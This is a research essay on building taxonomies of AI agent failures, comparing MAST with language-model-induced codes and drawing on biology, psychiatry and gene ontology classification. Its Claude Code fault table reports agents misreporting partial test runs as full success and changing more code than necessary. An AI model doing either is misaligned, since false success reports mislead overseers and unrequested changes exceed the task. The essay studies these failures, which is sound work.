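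On four other benchmarks, feedback with induced codes beat free-text feedback by 3.5 to 7.5 points. These tests did not include MAST, so they can't show whether induced codes are better than expert ones. They also may not show that categories are needed. In a separate test on TheoremQA, the researchers gave the search program the same diagnoses as codes, as a prose summary or as raw excerpts. Average accuracy was 61.1% with prose and 56.7% with either codes or excerpts, a difference within the variation between runs. Cemri and colleagues conclude that codes are useful because they can be written once and reused, not because of their format.

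In the software tests, an agent paused at set points to check its recent work against the list it had been given. SWE-agent solved 35 of 50 tasks with the induced codes and 34 with MAST, in one run with each. That difference is too small to show that either list is better. Without these checks it solved 25, far fewer than with either list.

The Claude Code tests give more detail about what the agent did differently. For one of the three runs, GPT-5 labelled the faults in every session using the induced codes, after the researchers had removed any text that revealed which list the agent had used:

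| | No list | MAST | Induced codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faults recorded | 51 | 36 | 48 |
| Changes to more code than necessary | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Partial test run reported as full success | 21 | 17 | 23 |
| Tasks solved, of 50 | 30 | 34 | 35 |

The agent committed fewer of the faults that the induced codes describe when it worked with MAST, but it solved one more task with the induced codes. Some faults matter more than others. The agent failed in 11 of the 12 sessions where it changed too much code, while misreporting a partial test run was common in successful sessions too. The sample is too small to explain the one-task difference, but it gives little reason to think the induced codes worked by preventing the faults they name.

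MAST was also at a disadvantage in these tests because six of its 14 failure modes concern coordination between agents, while SWE-agent and Claude Code each work as a single agent here. The tests therefore compare a general list made for another kind of system with a list made for the system being tested. Finding out whether a language model writes better categories than people do would require giving the same agent a list that experts wrote from the same traces.

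The last three rows of the table come from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The researchers had five recorded attempts at each task and used failure codes to help pick a successful one. They also tried replacing the Terminal-Bench codes with codes from unrelated domains. With codes from olympiad problems, accuracy was 74.2% for Terminus 2 and 72.4% for Claude Code, at least as high as with the Terminal-Bench codes. Cutting the list from 44 codes to 5 did not change accuracy for Terminus 2.

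The 89.9% result for ForgeCode came from a version of the selector that included a tie-breaking step based on MAST. In a like-for-like comparison without that step, accuracy was 87.6% with the induced codes and 88.8% with MAST. The selector also uses general signs of trouble, such as the number of errors in a trace, and these probably account for much of its success. The Terminal-Bench results are therefore poor evidence that a list of failure categories needs to come from the system it describes.

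Matching the codes to the domain may matter more when a language model reads them directly. In a search on MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 37.8% with the matching codes and 33.3% or 35.6% with codes from other domains. But the test had only 40 problems, so even the larger gap is less than two problems. Sorting the codes into three axes added 3.3 points on TheoremQA and 1.7 on MMLU-Pro compared with an unsorted list, but neither difference was statistically conclusive.

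The same team made both MAST and AdaMAST. It knows how to use MAST properly and reports several results that count against its new method, but it also chose the tests and had that method to promote. An independent repetition with several searches per list would be more informative than further benchmarks.

More elaborate methods of writing failure categories don't always produce more useful ones. Lu and colleagues used categories to predict, from part of an agent's trace, whether the agent would eventually fail. They compared categories from AutoTraceGT, the more elaborate method, with a list that a language model wrote in one go from a few examples. Across three sets of tasks and four language models, AutoTraceGT's categories had the higher AUROC in 7 of 12 comparisons. The simpler list had the higher AUROC in all four comparisons on Tau-Bench, which tests customer-service agents.

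A simulated robot provides a clearer case of repair. Gupta and colleagues applied their method to the robot's collisions as it moved through offices. The categories included thin protruding objects, blank walls and gaps that the robot misjudged. Training on 40,000 additional samples from places with these features reduced the robot's failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same number of samples from across the building reduced it only to 34%.

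The comparison is a fair test of whether to aim training at known weaknesses, but it doesn't show that a model was needed to find those weaknesses. Researchers had already identified several by hand, including glass doors and blank walls, so an expert's list might have directed the data collection just as well.

A list of failures can also make a monitor predict failure too often. Gupta and colleagues had a language model watch dashcam videos and warn of collisions. Giving it their crash categories raised the share of collisions it caught in one test set from 43% to 71%, but also raised false alarms from 15% to 28%. Cemri and colleagues saw a similar effect with a language model predicting whether an agent's run had succeeded. Making it check the run against every failure code on the list in turn reduced its balanced accuracy on TheoremQA by 0.13 to 0.24, because it found real faults in successful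 runs and predicted failure. It did better when it had the list only for reference.

### Comparing one system with another

The more closely a list fits one system, the less it may have in common with a list for another. Cemri and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

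If two lists of 20 codes have 5 in common, each shares 25% of its codes with the other, but their index is 5/35, or 0.14, because they contain 35 different codes between them. The average index for pairs of AdaMAST lists from six domains, including competitive programming, science questions and a simulated marketplace, was also 0.14.

When the researchers mapped the codes to broad families, such as loops and formatting errors, the average rose to 0.50. The systems shared many kinds of failure, but the specific codes differed.

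Cemri and colleagues take the low overlap as evidence that AdaMAST adapts to each system. But a language model might also write a different list each time it reads traces from the same system, so the figure needs a baseline. Lu and colleagues checked this for AutoTraceGT by running it three times with the same language model on separate sets of traces from the same source. The resulting lists resembled one another more than they resembled lists made from other sources or with other models. When they changed only the language model, the lists for a given source still had more in common than chance would explain. This makes it more likely that differences between induced lists reflect the systems, though it doesn't establish how much the systems account for AdaMAST's low overlap of 0.14.

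Low overlap makes systems hard to compare. Suppose a company has one agent that writes software and another that answers science questions. If "changes unrelated files" accounts for 30% of the first agent's failures and "physical law violation" for 30% of the second's, the company can't tell from these figures which agent is more reliable or whether they share a weakness. It could map both codes to broad families, but it would then lose the detail that made them useful for repair.

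Applying one induced list to every system avoids this problem, but the list may fit some systems better than others. Cemri and colleagues used the final list from their OlympiadBench search to label failures in the original system and in three others, developed with free-text feedback, MAST and induced codes respectively. The label "checker final answer incorrect" applied eight times to the system built with induced codes and never to the others. That system's checker may have been worse, but the list also came from that system's own development, so it may describe that checker more closely than it describes the others.

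The three axes allow a partial comparison between systems, based on their shares of system, role and domain failures, but these shares depend on how developers build each system. During the OlympiadBench search, role failures rose from 39.8% to 46.9% of the total as the program added more roles. For a single agent, the role share also depends on whether AdaMAST generated role codes for phases such as planning and checking or left that axis empty. With MAST's fixed list, evaluators can count the same 14 failure modes in every system, but the counts are comparable only between systems in which all 14 could occur.

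## What biology learned from classifying by similarity and by descent

Biologists have long wanted one classification that works for every organism, much as evaluators want one list of failures for every AI system. From the late 1950s, biologists argued about how to build it. Some trusted specialists to judge which features mattered, some wanted computers to group organisms by overall similarity, and others wanted to group them by descent alone.

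### Three ways to place a crocodile

The zoologist Ernst Mayr defended expert systematics. He held that a classification should reflect both the order in which lineages split and how far each one changed afterwards, and he left specialists to decide which features deserved the most weight. Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath thought this left too much to opinion. In *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963), which they followed with *Numerical Taxonomy* (1973), they set out a procedure that anyone could repeat:

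1. Choose the organisms to compare.
2. Record as many characters as possible. A character is a feature that can differ between organisms, such as the number of chambers in the heart.
3. Give every character equal weight.
4. Calculate the overall similarity of each pair, for example as the share of characters on which the two agree.
5. Group the most similar organisms, usually with a computer.

A biologist could do all this without knowing how the organisms had evolved.

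The German entomologist Willi Hennig (1966), in *Phylogenetic Systematics*, argued instead that descent should provide biology's general reference system. His approach, which biologists now call cladistics, groups organisms by shared derived characters. These are features that first appeared in the ancestor of a group and that its members inherited. Features from a much older ancestor don't count, because more distant relatives may have them too. To tell old features from new ones, biologists look at an outgroup, a species outside the group they are classifying. A salamander can serve as the outgroup for a lizard, a crocodile and a bird:

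| Character | Salamander | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-chambered heart | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Muscular gizzard | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feathers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Wings | No | No | No | Yes |
| Warm blood | No | No | No | Yes |
| Toothless beak | No | No | No | Yes |
| Short, fused tail bones | No | No | No | Yes |

The crocodile matches the lizard on five of the seven characters and the bird on two, so overall similarity groups it with the lizard. But the five matches with the lizard are all features that both animals lack, as the salamander does, so they are not evidence that lizards and crocodiles share an ancestor that birds don't. The heart and the gizzard are the only derived characters that two of the three animals share, and they group the crocodile with the bird.

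Mayr accepted that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, but he kept birds in a class of their own because they had changed so much. Grouping by overall similarity gives the same result here, though Mayr reached it by judgement. Cladists accept only monophyletic groups, which consist of an ancestor and all its descendants. They therefore reject a group that includes lizards and crocodiles but not birds, and they classify birds as reptiles.

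Cladistics also depends on which characters biologists choose. A mouse has a four-chambered heart and warm blood but none of the other five features. The bird shares two derived characters with the mouse, as many as it shares with the crocodile, so the table doesn't show which is the closer relative. Biologists answer the question with more characters, including DNA, which show that birds and mammals evolved warm blood separately.

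### Why overall similarity lost ground

Warm blood is an example of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same feature. Numerical taxonomy became less popular as a general basis for classification partly because it only counts shared features, so it can't distinguish features inherited from a common ancestor from those that evolved separately.

Unequal rates of change cause a different error. Suppose that birds changed much faster than crocodiles after the two lineages split, and that biologists measure these genetic distances:

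| | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salamander | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Lizard | | 4 | 9 |
| Crocodile | | | 7 |

These figures fit a tree in which crocodiles and birds are closest relatives. Since they split, the crocodile has changed by 1 unit and the bird by 6. Simple clustering would still group the lizard with the crocodile, because neither has changed much and they are only 4 units apart.

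The same distances can give the right answer if biologists compare them differently. There are three ways to divide the four animals into two pairs, and each gives a total distance within the pairs:

- Crocodile with bird, lizard with salamander: 7 + 5 = 12
- Crocodile with lizard, bird with salamander: 4 + 10 = 14
- Crocodile with salamander, bird with lizard: 5 + 9 = 14

The lowest total gives the true tree. All three totals include the bird's 6 units of change, so they can't affect the comparison. Neighbour-joining, which Naruya Saitou and Masatoshi Nei published in 1987, makes this kind of correction for larger numbers of species.

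Equal weighting also requires a judgment about what counts as one character. Feathers, wings, a beak and a short tail could count as four characters or as one adaptation to flight. If they count as one, the crocodile matches the lizard and the bird on two of four characters each, so similarity no longer favors grouping it with the lizard. Counting every possible property would not help, because by Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem all pairs would then be equally similar. Equal weighting of benchmark scores has the same problem if several of the tests measure one skill.

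Much of numerical taxonomy survived. Biologists still use characters to calculate distances between organisms, and they still run repeatable algorithms. When they can't grow microbes in a laboratory, they use clusters of similar DNA as stand-ins for species. They gave up only the idea that overall similarity should define the groups in a general classification.

### How one molecule overturned an expert grouping

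Biologists once divided all life into eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, and prokaryotes, whose cells do not. Lacking a nucleus is weak evidence of common descent, just as lacking feathers is, but specialists had few other visible features by which to classify microbes.

In 1977 Carl Woese and George Fox compared ribosomal RNA instead. This molecule is part of the ribosome, which builds proteins in every cell. According to *Nothing in Evolution Makes Sense Except in the Light of Genomics*, Woese chose it because it was plentiful and suited the laboratory methods of the 1970s. The paper also explains that the ribosome is so central to the cell that it has changed little, so even very different organisms can be compared.

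According to *The discovery of archaea*, Woese and Fox's main evidence was a table of similarity coefficients for pairs of RNA sequences. The sequences came from three eukaryotes, five typical bacteria, the chloroplasts of a water plant and four microbes that produce methane. Pairs from the same group were much more similar than pairs from different groups, and the methane producers formed a group separate from both the bacteria and the eukaryotes. Woese and Fox therefore proposed three ancient lines of descent instead of two, and biologists now call the new group archaea.

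Their table of similarities resembles those of numerical taxonomy, which gives many characters equal weight, but Woese compared a single molecule that he had chosen because of what he knew about cells. An expert's choice of feature thus allowed the data to overturn an expert grouping. Differences in cell membranes and in how cells copy and use their genes later supported the division. Most AI failure categories lack this kind of independent confirmation, because the evidence for them comes from the same transcripts or scores that led researchers to propose them.

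The number of main branches is still disputed. *The expanding Asgard archaea invoke novel insights into Tree of Life* traces a rival two-branch tree to James Lake's work in 1988. In that tree, eukaryotes arose from within the archaea, so a group of archaea without eukaryotes would leave out some descendants of its common ancestor, just as a group of reptiles without birds does.

### Standard ranks and human thresholds

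Even where experts agreed on groups, their ranks were hard to compare. Felsenstein (1985) observed in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* that the fly genus *Drosophila* is probably as old as the primates, an entire order of mammals. An order normally contains many genera, so comparing diversity "per genus" in flies and primates would mean comparing very different things.

The Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB), which its developers introduced in November 2017, standardises the ranks of bacteria and archaea. *GTDB release 10*, from April 2025, covers 715,230 bacterial and 17,245 archaeal genomes. It defines species by similarity and higher groups by descent. Genomes generally belong to the same species if the DNA they share is at least 95% identical on average. For higher groups, software builds a tree from 120 proteins for bacteria and a separate set for archaea, then gives each branching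 point a relative evolutionary divergence (RED):

$$\text{RED} = p + \frac{d}{u}(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the RED of the previous branching point, $d$ is the length of the branch from that point to the current one, and $u$ is the average distance from the previous point to the living organisms descended from the current one. The root has a RED of 0 and living organisms have a RED of 1.

Suppose two branching points come directly after the root, so $p$ is 0 for both. In a fast-changing lineage, the branch leading to the point is 0.6 long and its living descendants are another 0.6 away, which gives 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. In a slow-changing lineage, both lengths are 0.1, which also gives 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The two groups can have the same rank, even though organisms in the first may be 1.2 apart and those in the second only 0.2.

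A fixed limit on difference would treat the two groups very differently. *The dynamic history of prokaryotic phyla* gives the example of *Mycoplasma*, a genus of fast-evolving bacteria. Under one such limit, this single genus would count as two phyla, which are among the highest ranks in biology.

GTDB changed the classification of 58% of bacterial genomes and 93% of archaeal genomes, according to *Proposal of names for 329 higher rank taxa*. It merged some groups, split others, and moved others to a different rank. *GTDB-Tk* describes software that automatically places new genomes, which had taken specialists a lot of work and depended on their judgement.

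The software applies decisions that people still had to make, including the choice of proteins, the 95% limit and the points on the RED scale where one rank ends and the next begins. The 95% limit also can't define species by itself. If genome A is 96% identical to B, and B is 96% identical to C, then A and C may be only 93% identical, so someone needs a rule for whether all three belong to the same species.

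People are also still responsible for names. When two named groups merge, the rules of biological naming usually favour the older name. When members of a genus belong in separate parts of the tree, GTDB adds a letter to the names of those that don't belong with the original species. *Genomes from bacteria associated with the canine oral cavity* gives the example *Actinomyces_B*. The developers also follow other biologists' proposals, and *GTDB* says the database reflects "changes in taxonomic opinion", among other things.

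A consistent classification may still be a poor guide to what organisms do. *Quantitatively Partitioning Microbial Genomic Traits among Taxonomic Ranks* points out that GTDB leaves traits such as shape and metabolism out of its classification. Researchers therefore have to test how well GTDB's groups predict those traits.

### Family trees of AI models

AI models also have ancestors. Developers fine-tune an existing model by training it further, merge several models by combining the numbers inside them, or distill a model by training another on its outputs. Unlike biologists, developers sometimes record exactly which model came from which.

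*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses records for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One family, starting from IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. Five of the original's 18 direct descendants are fine-tuned versions, and the rest are compressed copies. Some lines of descent on the site are almost 40 generations long.

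Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, short records of details such as licence, language and task. Related models had more similar metadata than random pairs. But siblings, models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If each model had changed at random, siblings would resemble their parent more than each other, because each would have changed in different ways.

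Laufer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models tend to change in the same ways. The models' records list fewer languages than their parents' records do, and more often list only English. The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent-child links, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering of the licences.

Siblings may resemble each other partly because a fine-tuned model's record can include a tag naming its parent, which siblings share and the parent lacks. Their longer written descriptions were also similar, but software writes some of those automatically. The study is good evidence about how developers describe and adapt models, but metadata can't show whether related models succeed and fail at the same tasks.

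Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, compared what models write. They adapted a measure from genetics that compares how common each variant of a gene is in two populations. Each model takes the place of a population, an unfinished text takes the place of a gene, and the possible continuations take the place of its variants. The similarity of two models is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a\mid g)^2\right)\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a\mid g)^2\right)}}$$

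where $P_1(a\mid g)$ is how often the first model continues text $g$ with $a$. Suppose there is one text, which the first model continues with "four" half the time and "five" half the time, while the second writes "four" or "nine" equally often. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the bottom is 0.5, so $S$ is 0.5. The distance between the models is −log $S$, or about 0.69, and models with identical habits have a distance of 0.

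Yax and colleagues chose 128 unfinished texts, with 32 continuations of each, to balance cost and precision. They ran the method once with texts about mathematics and once with computer code. Because models break words into pieces differently, the researchers compared only the first four characters of each continuation. They then used neighbour-joining to turn the distances into trees.

The first test of the method used five Mistral-family models whose developers had disclosed the models' ancestry. The mathematics texts gave the correct tree, while the code texts gave the correct branches but put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, most families formed recognisable groups.

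The exceptions show that similar training data can look like common descent. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models came from different developers but ended up close together on the tree. Yax and colleagues point out that all three had trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The tree also can't show Mistral 7B as the ancestor of other models in the sample. Neighbour-joining puts every model at the tip of a branch because it was designed for biology, where common ancestors are normally extinct.

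Yax and colleagues also used the distances to predict scores on six benchmarks. They left out one model family at a time, learned from the others how distances related to scores, and predicted the missing family's scores. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68. Some of that correlation may reflect model size, since the trees also separated Llama models by their number of parameters. But the prediction used only similarity, so an evaluator may be able to estimate a new model's scores without knowing its ancestry.

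### Thousands of models, far fewer independent ones

Ancestry matters much more when researchers calculate statistics across many models. Felsenstein explained why in a paper about species. Biologists often tested whether two features, such as brain and body size, were correlated across many species, treating each species as a separate observation.

If one species has a bigger brain and a bigger body than another, the pair can't show that the two features generally go together, because any two points lie on a line. If each species then gives rise to 100 others that are almost identical to it, even a random sample of 50 of the 200 will probably show a significant correlation, although the evidence still amounts to two species.

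Felsenstein simulated a similar case with two groups of 20 species. Ordinary regression found a significant relationship (p < 0.05), though there was none within either group. He calculated that the 40 species were equivalent to about three independent observations. Rank-based statistics did little better, with a p-value just under 0.065.

The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose two developers release base models A and B, and others fine-tune each one three times:

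| Model | Mathematics score | Reading score |
|---|---|---|
| A, version 1 | 38 | 52 |
| A, version 2 | 40 | 50 |
| A, version 3 | 42 | 48 |
| B, version 1 | 68 | 82 |
| B, version 2 | 70 | 80 |
| B, version 3 | 72 | 78 |

Across all six models, mathematics and reading scores have a correlation of 0.98, mostly because family B is better than family A at both. Within each family the correlation is −1, because every version that is better at mathematics is worse at reading. The overall correlation is therefore not strong evidence of a general ability.

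A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much information relatives add. If $n$ models belong to families of $m$ members each, and scores within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, then for estimating an average score they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With 4,000 models in 40 families of 100 and a correlation of 0.8, that is 4,000/80.2, or about 50. Ordinary factor analysis treats every model as a separate observation, so a leaderboard study such as Kearns's, with 4,395 models, may have much less evidence than its size suggests. Its factors could still be real, but measures of statistical confidence that ignore ancestry would be too optimistic.

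Felsenstein's solution is to analyse the differences between related species. Biologists call these differences independent contrasts. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between another pair of sisters. The biologist divides each difference by $\sqrt{v_1+v_2}$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the lengths of the two branches, because longer branches allow more change, then replaces the pair with an estimate of their ancestor and repeats. A tree of $n$ species gives $n-1$ contrasts.

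Evaluators have an advantage here because a model's ancestor is often still available. They can subtract the base model's scores from those of each fine-tuned version, then test whether the changes in mathematics and reading scores are correlated.

The method assumes that changes on different branches are independent and as likely to go up as down. Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models change in similar ways, which suggests that this assumption often fails for AI models, perhaps because many developers fine-tune on the same popular datasets. Felsenstein warns of a similar problem with species that live under the same conditions.

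Including related models in a sample can also make predictions look better than they are. Saban predicted one model's failures by copying the results of the model most similar to it. The sample included both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-nano, which are presumably close relatives, so the result may not carry over to a model from a new developer. Leaving out whole model families, as Yax and colleagues did, is a harder and fairer test.

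Felsenstein says ancestry matters for every feature except those that adapt almost immediately to present conditions, and he doubts that many features of species do. Some features of AI models may come closer to doing so, such as following a required answer format, which a little fine-tuning can change. Evaluators can check by testing whether sibling models are more alike in that feature than unrelated models are.

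### Where the comparison fails

Capabilities and failures don't form lineages of their own, even though models have ancestors. If two unrelated models both treat feet as inches, neither error descends from the other. A cladist would dismiss the similarity as convergence, but an evaluator has good reason to group the errors, since the same check on units might fix both. Failure categories are more like "predator" or "antibiotic-resistant" than like species, so the cladists' main objection to grouping by similarity doesn't apply to them.

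Ancestry is still worth recording as a feature of each failure. If a base model learned something false, its fine-tuned versions may have inherited it, so a developer who finds the error in one version should test the others. When the same error turns up in unrelated models, shared training data or a difficult task is a more likely explanation.

A tree also only approximates the descent of AI models, because a merged model has at least two parents. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their comparison of relatives for this reason. They suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected network.

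Distillation is harder to trace because the links they studied don't record it. The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that Hou and colleagues tested began as another company's open model and was then trained on R1's outputs, so it inherited something from both. Bacteria also pass genes between distant lineages, but biologists can build trees from proteins that nearly all bacteria have. It isn't obvious which part of an AI model could serve the same purpose.

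Anyone can also upload an exact copy of an open model under a new name. If evaluators count the copy as another model that fails to convert units, the failure will look more common even though they have learned nothing new about it.

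## Expert and statistical classifications in psychiatry, genetics and tumour diagnosis

Psychiatrists can't settle a dispute over categories by drawing a family tree, because mental disorders, like AI failures, don't descend from one another. But they can compare an expert classification with a statistical one, as can neuroscientists, geneticists and pathologists. In genetics and tumour diagnosis, such comparisons led experts to revise their classifications. In psychiatry, supporters of the two approaches are still arguing, partly because they disagree about what would count as a test.

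### Mental disorders by committee and by correlation

Committees of specialists write the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) for the American Psychiatric Association. They define each disorder as a category, usually with a list of symptoms and a rule for how many a patient must have. A diagnosis of major depressive disorder requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest.

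Kotov, Krueger and colleagues (2017), in *The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP)*, credit the editions since 1980 with giving psychiatry a common language, but they argue that the categories are too mixed and their boundaries arbitrary. The rule for depression illustrates both complaints. It requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, and 227 different combinations meet it. Two patients can qualify with only one symptom in common, while a patient with four symptoms doesn't qualify. Many patients also meet the criteria for several disorders, which may mean that the committees have split some conditions into several.

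Clinicians don't always agree on the diagnoses either. In field trials for the fifth edition, kappa for major depressive disorder was 0.28, which *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports as "questionable". Suppose two clinicians each diagnose the disorder in 30 of the same 100 patients. With a kappa of 0.28, they would agree on about 70 patients, compared with 58 by chance. Only half of the patients whom one clinician diagnosed would get the same diagnosis from the other. According to Kotov and colleagues, 40% of the diagnoses in the trials fell short of even a relaxed standard for agreement.

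Reliability figures can vary greatly with how patients are interviewed. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people took the interview twice, and kappa was 0.77 for major depressive disorder but only 0.29 for social anxiety disorder. Both this study and the field trials used DSM-5 diagnoses, so the definition of depression can't be the only reason for the low figure in the field trials. A standardised interview probably makes it easier to get the same answer twice, but the two studies also interviewed different people.

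HiTOP, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, is a rival to the DSM that a consortium of clinical researchers built from studies of how symptoms, traits and diagnoses occur together. Many of these studies used factor analysis. Symptoms that tend to rise and fall together form narrow groups, and related groups form broader ones:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Component | Performance anxiety: fear of working, reading, eating or drinking in front of others |
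| Syndrome | Social anxiety: performance anxiety and anxiety about talking to people |
| Subfactor | Fear: social anxiety, agoraphobia and specific phobias |
| Spectrum | Internalizing: fear, distress, eating problems and sexual problems |
| Superspectrum | A general factor that all mental disorders share |

Every entry is a scale that runs from normal to severe, so a patient with four symptoms of depression scores slightly lower than one with five. Kotov and colleagues report that disorders with poor agreement as categories often have excellent reliability as scales. Some of that gain is expected, because a small difference between two ratings changes a score only slightly but can move a patient across a diagnostic boundary. Doctors who use scales still have to decide which scores call for treatment.

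HiTOP also depends on expert judgement. No single analysis produced it, so the consortium had to decide how to combine many studies, each of which involved its own choices, such as how to rotate factors. Some of the studies analysed correlations among DSM diagnoses, so the DSM committees' decisions influenced the system meant to replace those diagnoses.

Gerald Haeffel and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2022, arguing that symptoms can occur together without sharing a cause. Tiredness, low mood and weight gain, for example, can come from depression or from an underactive thyroid, which need different treatments. They compared HiTOP to a folk classification that groups whales with sharks. Biologists who grouped organisms by overall similarity had the same trouble with convergent evolution, in which distantly related species independently develop similar traits.

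Members of the HiTOP consortium replied that the system describes symptoms and does not claim to explain them, that researchers can revise it when new data contradict it, and that outside evidence supports it. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* (2025) likewise reports that researchers have validated many parts of HiTOP against genetics, the course of illness and response to treatment.

The reply is reasonable for a descriptive system, but it means accepting that a HiTOP score may not identify what is wrong with a patient. Evidence that the scales predict the course of an illness also does not by itself show that they work better than DSM diagnoses. A trial could test that by basing some patients' treatment on their HiTOP scores and others' on their DSM diagnoses, then comparing how many recover. *The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) in Psychiatric Practice and Research*, by HiTOP's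 developers, makes the more modest claim that the system can complement traditional classifications.

### Brain functions from 18,155 articles

Dissatisfaction with the DSM also led the US National Institute of Mental Health to create the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC). Experts designed this scheme too, but it starts from basic brain systems instead of disorders. Its domains include positive valence (responses to reward), negative valence (responses to threat and loss) and social processes.

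Beam, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*, derived a rival set of domains from 18,155 articles that reported where in the brain activity had occurred. Their method has five steps:

1. Record which of 1,683 terms for mental functions each article uses, and which of 118 brain structures it reports as active.
2. Calculate how strongly each term is associated with each structure.
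3. Group structures that have similar associations into circuits, using k-means, a clustering algorithm that produces as many groups as the researcher requests.
4. Give each circuit between 5 and 25 terms, choosing the number that makes it easiest to predict the structures from the terms and the terms from the structures.
5. Name each domain after the term that has the most connections to its other terms.

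The second step uses pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(t,s) = \log\frac{P(t,s)}{P(t)\,P(s)}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the share of articles that contain term $t$, $P(s)$ is the share that report structure $s$, and $P(t,s)$ is the share with both. Suppose a term occurs in 2% of articles and a structure in 10%. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.2% of articles. If they occur together in 1%, the fraction is 5 and the association is strong.

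This measure favours rare terms. The 25 terms most strongly associated with the left amygdala each occurred in at most 0.2% of articles. Beam and colleagues therefore used an ordinary correlation to choose the terms for each circuit, which gave the amygdala's circuit more familiar terms such as "fear", "emotion" and "memory".

They tried every number of domains from 2 to 50 and used six for their main comparison: memory, reward, cognition, vision, language and manipulation. They say no number is best for every purpose, and chose six partly because it was easy to interpret. None of the six is a domain for emotion, and terms for it appear under memory, reward and cognition. Memory and emotion separate when there are eight domains.

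To compare these domains with RDoC and the DSM, the researchers first turned each expert category into a list of terms and a set of brain structures. They then ran three tests:

| Test | What it measures | Differences between schemes (99.9% confidence intervals) |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | How well the brain structures in an article predict the functions it mentions (AUROC) | Data-derived domains ahead of RDoC by 0.019–0.073 and of the DSM by 0.032–0.111 |
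| Modularity | How much more articles differ between domains than within them | Data-derived domains ahead of RDoC by 0.031–0.044; DSM ahead of RDoC by 0.029–0.045 |
| Generalisability | How closely single articles resemble the typical pattern for their domain | Data-derived domains ahead of the DSM by 0.051–0.179; RDoC ahead of the DSM by 0.012–0.157 |

The data-derived domains did well in all three tests, though they did not clearly beat both the DSM and RDoC in every one. The DSM scored higher than RDoC on modularity, which surprised Beam and colleagues because RDoC's experts had set out to follow brain circuits and the DSM's had not. The DSM did badly in the first test, where its category for psychotic disorders predicted no better than chance.

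The researchers measured reproducibility on 1,816 articles they had kept out of the earlier steps, so the result does not only reflect how well the domains fit the articles used to make them. But the data-derived domains had a smaller advantage when neural networks replaced the simpler classifiers. When the networks predicted functions from brain structures, these domains no longer performed better than either alternative at the 99.9% confidence level.

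The comparison also favours the data-derived domains. The researchers set the number of terms in each of these domains by how well the terms and brain structures predicted each other, which is close to what the first test measures. They chose the terms for RDoC and the DSM by similarity in meaning to the schemes' own wording. And the DSM's committees wrote their categories for diagnosing patients, not for predicting brain scan results.

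The articles also all come from one field with shared habits. If researchers who study fear usually look for activity in the amygdala, "fear" and the amygdala will occur together in new articles as well as old ones. Beam and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Testing on new articles can show that a pattern is stable in the literature, but the brain may still be organised differently.

Beam and colleagues cite research that used medical records to rate patients on RDoC's domains and found that the ratings predicted how soon patients returned to hospital. Readmission times would be a fairer basis for comparing RDoC with the six data-derived domains, because they come from outside the literature and don't depend on any scheme for sorting brain functions.

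### Genes grouped by curators and by networks

The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for what genes do. Curators read the literature and arrange terms from general to specific in three branches: cellular components, biological processes and molecular functions. If an experiment picks out 200 genes, biologists can look for terms that apply to more of them than expected by chance.

The Gene Ontology had 34,765 terms by the time Dutkowski, Kramer and colleagues published *A gene ontology inferred from molecular networks* (2013). The paper argues that curators had trouble applying consistent standards at that scale and gave more coverage to well-studied processes. Its alternative, the network-extracted ontology (NeXO), uses four networks of yeast genes. The first links genes whose proteins physically bind to each other, the second links genes whose deletion has similar effects, the third links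 genes that are active at the same times, and the fourth combines several kinds of evidence.

An algorithm builds NeXO as follows:

1. It joins genes, and then groups of genes, that have similar patterns of links, until they form a single tree in which every group has two parts.
2. It removes groups that do not help to explain the links, so that a group can have more than two parts. It also gives some groups a second parent, because one component can belong to two larger systems.
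3. It matches each group with at most one Gene Ontology term, based on which genes they share and where they sit in each hierarchy. A matched group takes the curators' name, and the rest mostly have only a number.

The result has 4,123 terms. It recovered 58% of the curated terms for cellular components, including the parts of the proteasome (which breaks down proteins) and how they fit together. It recovered only about a quarter of the terms for processes and functions. The missing terms tended to have few links among their genes, so the choice of data limited which categories the algorithm could find.

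Some of the agreement with the curators could have been circular, because Dutkowski and colleagues had used the Gene Ontology to set thresholds for two of the networks. The results were very similar when they left those two out.

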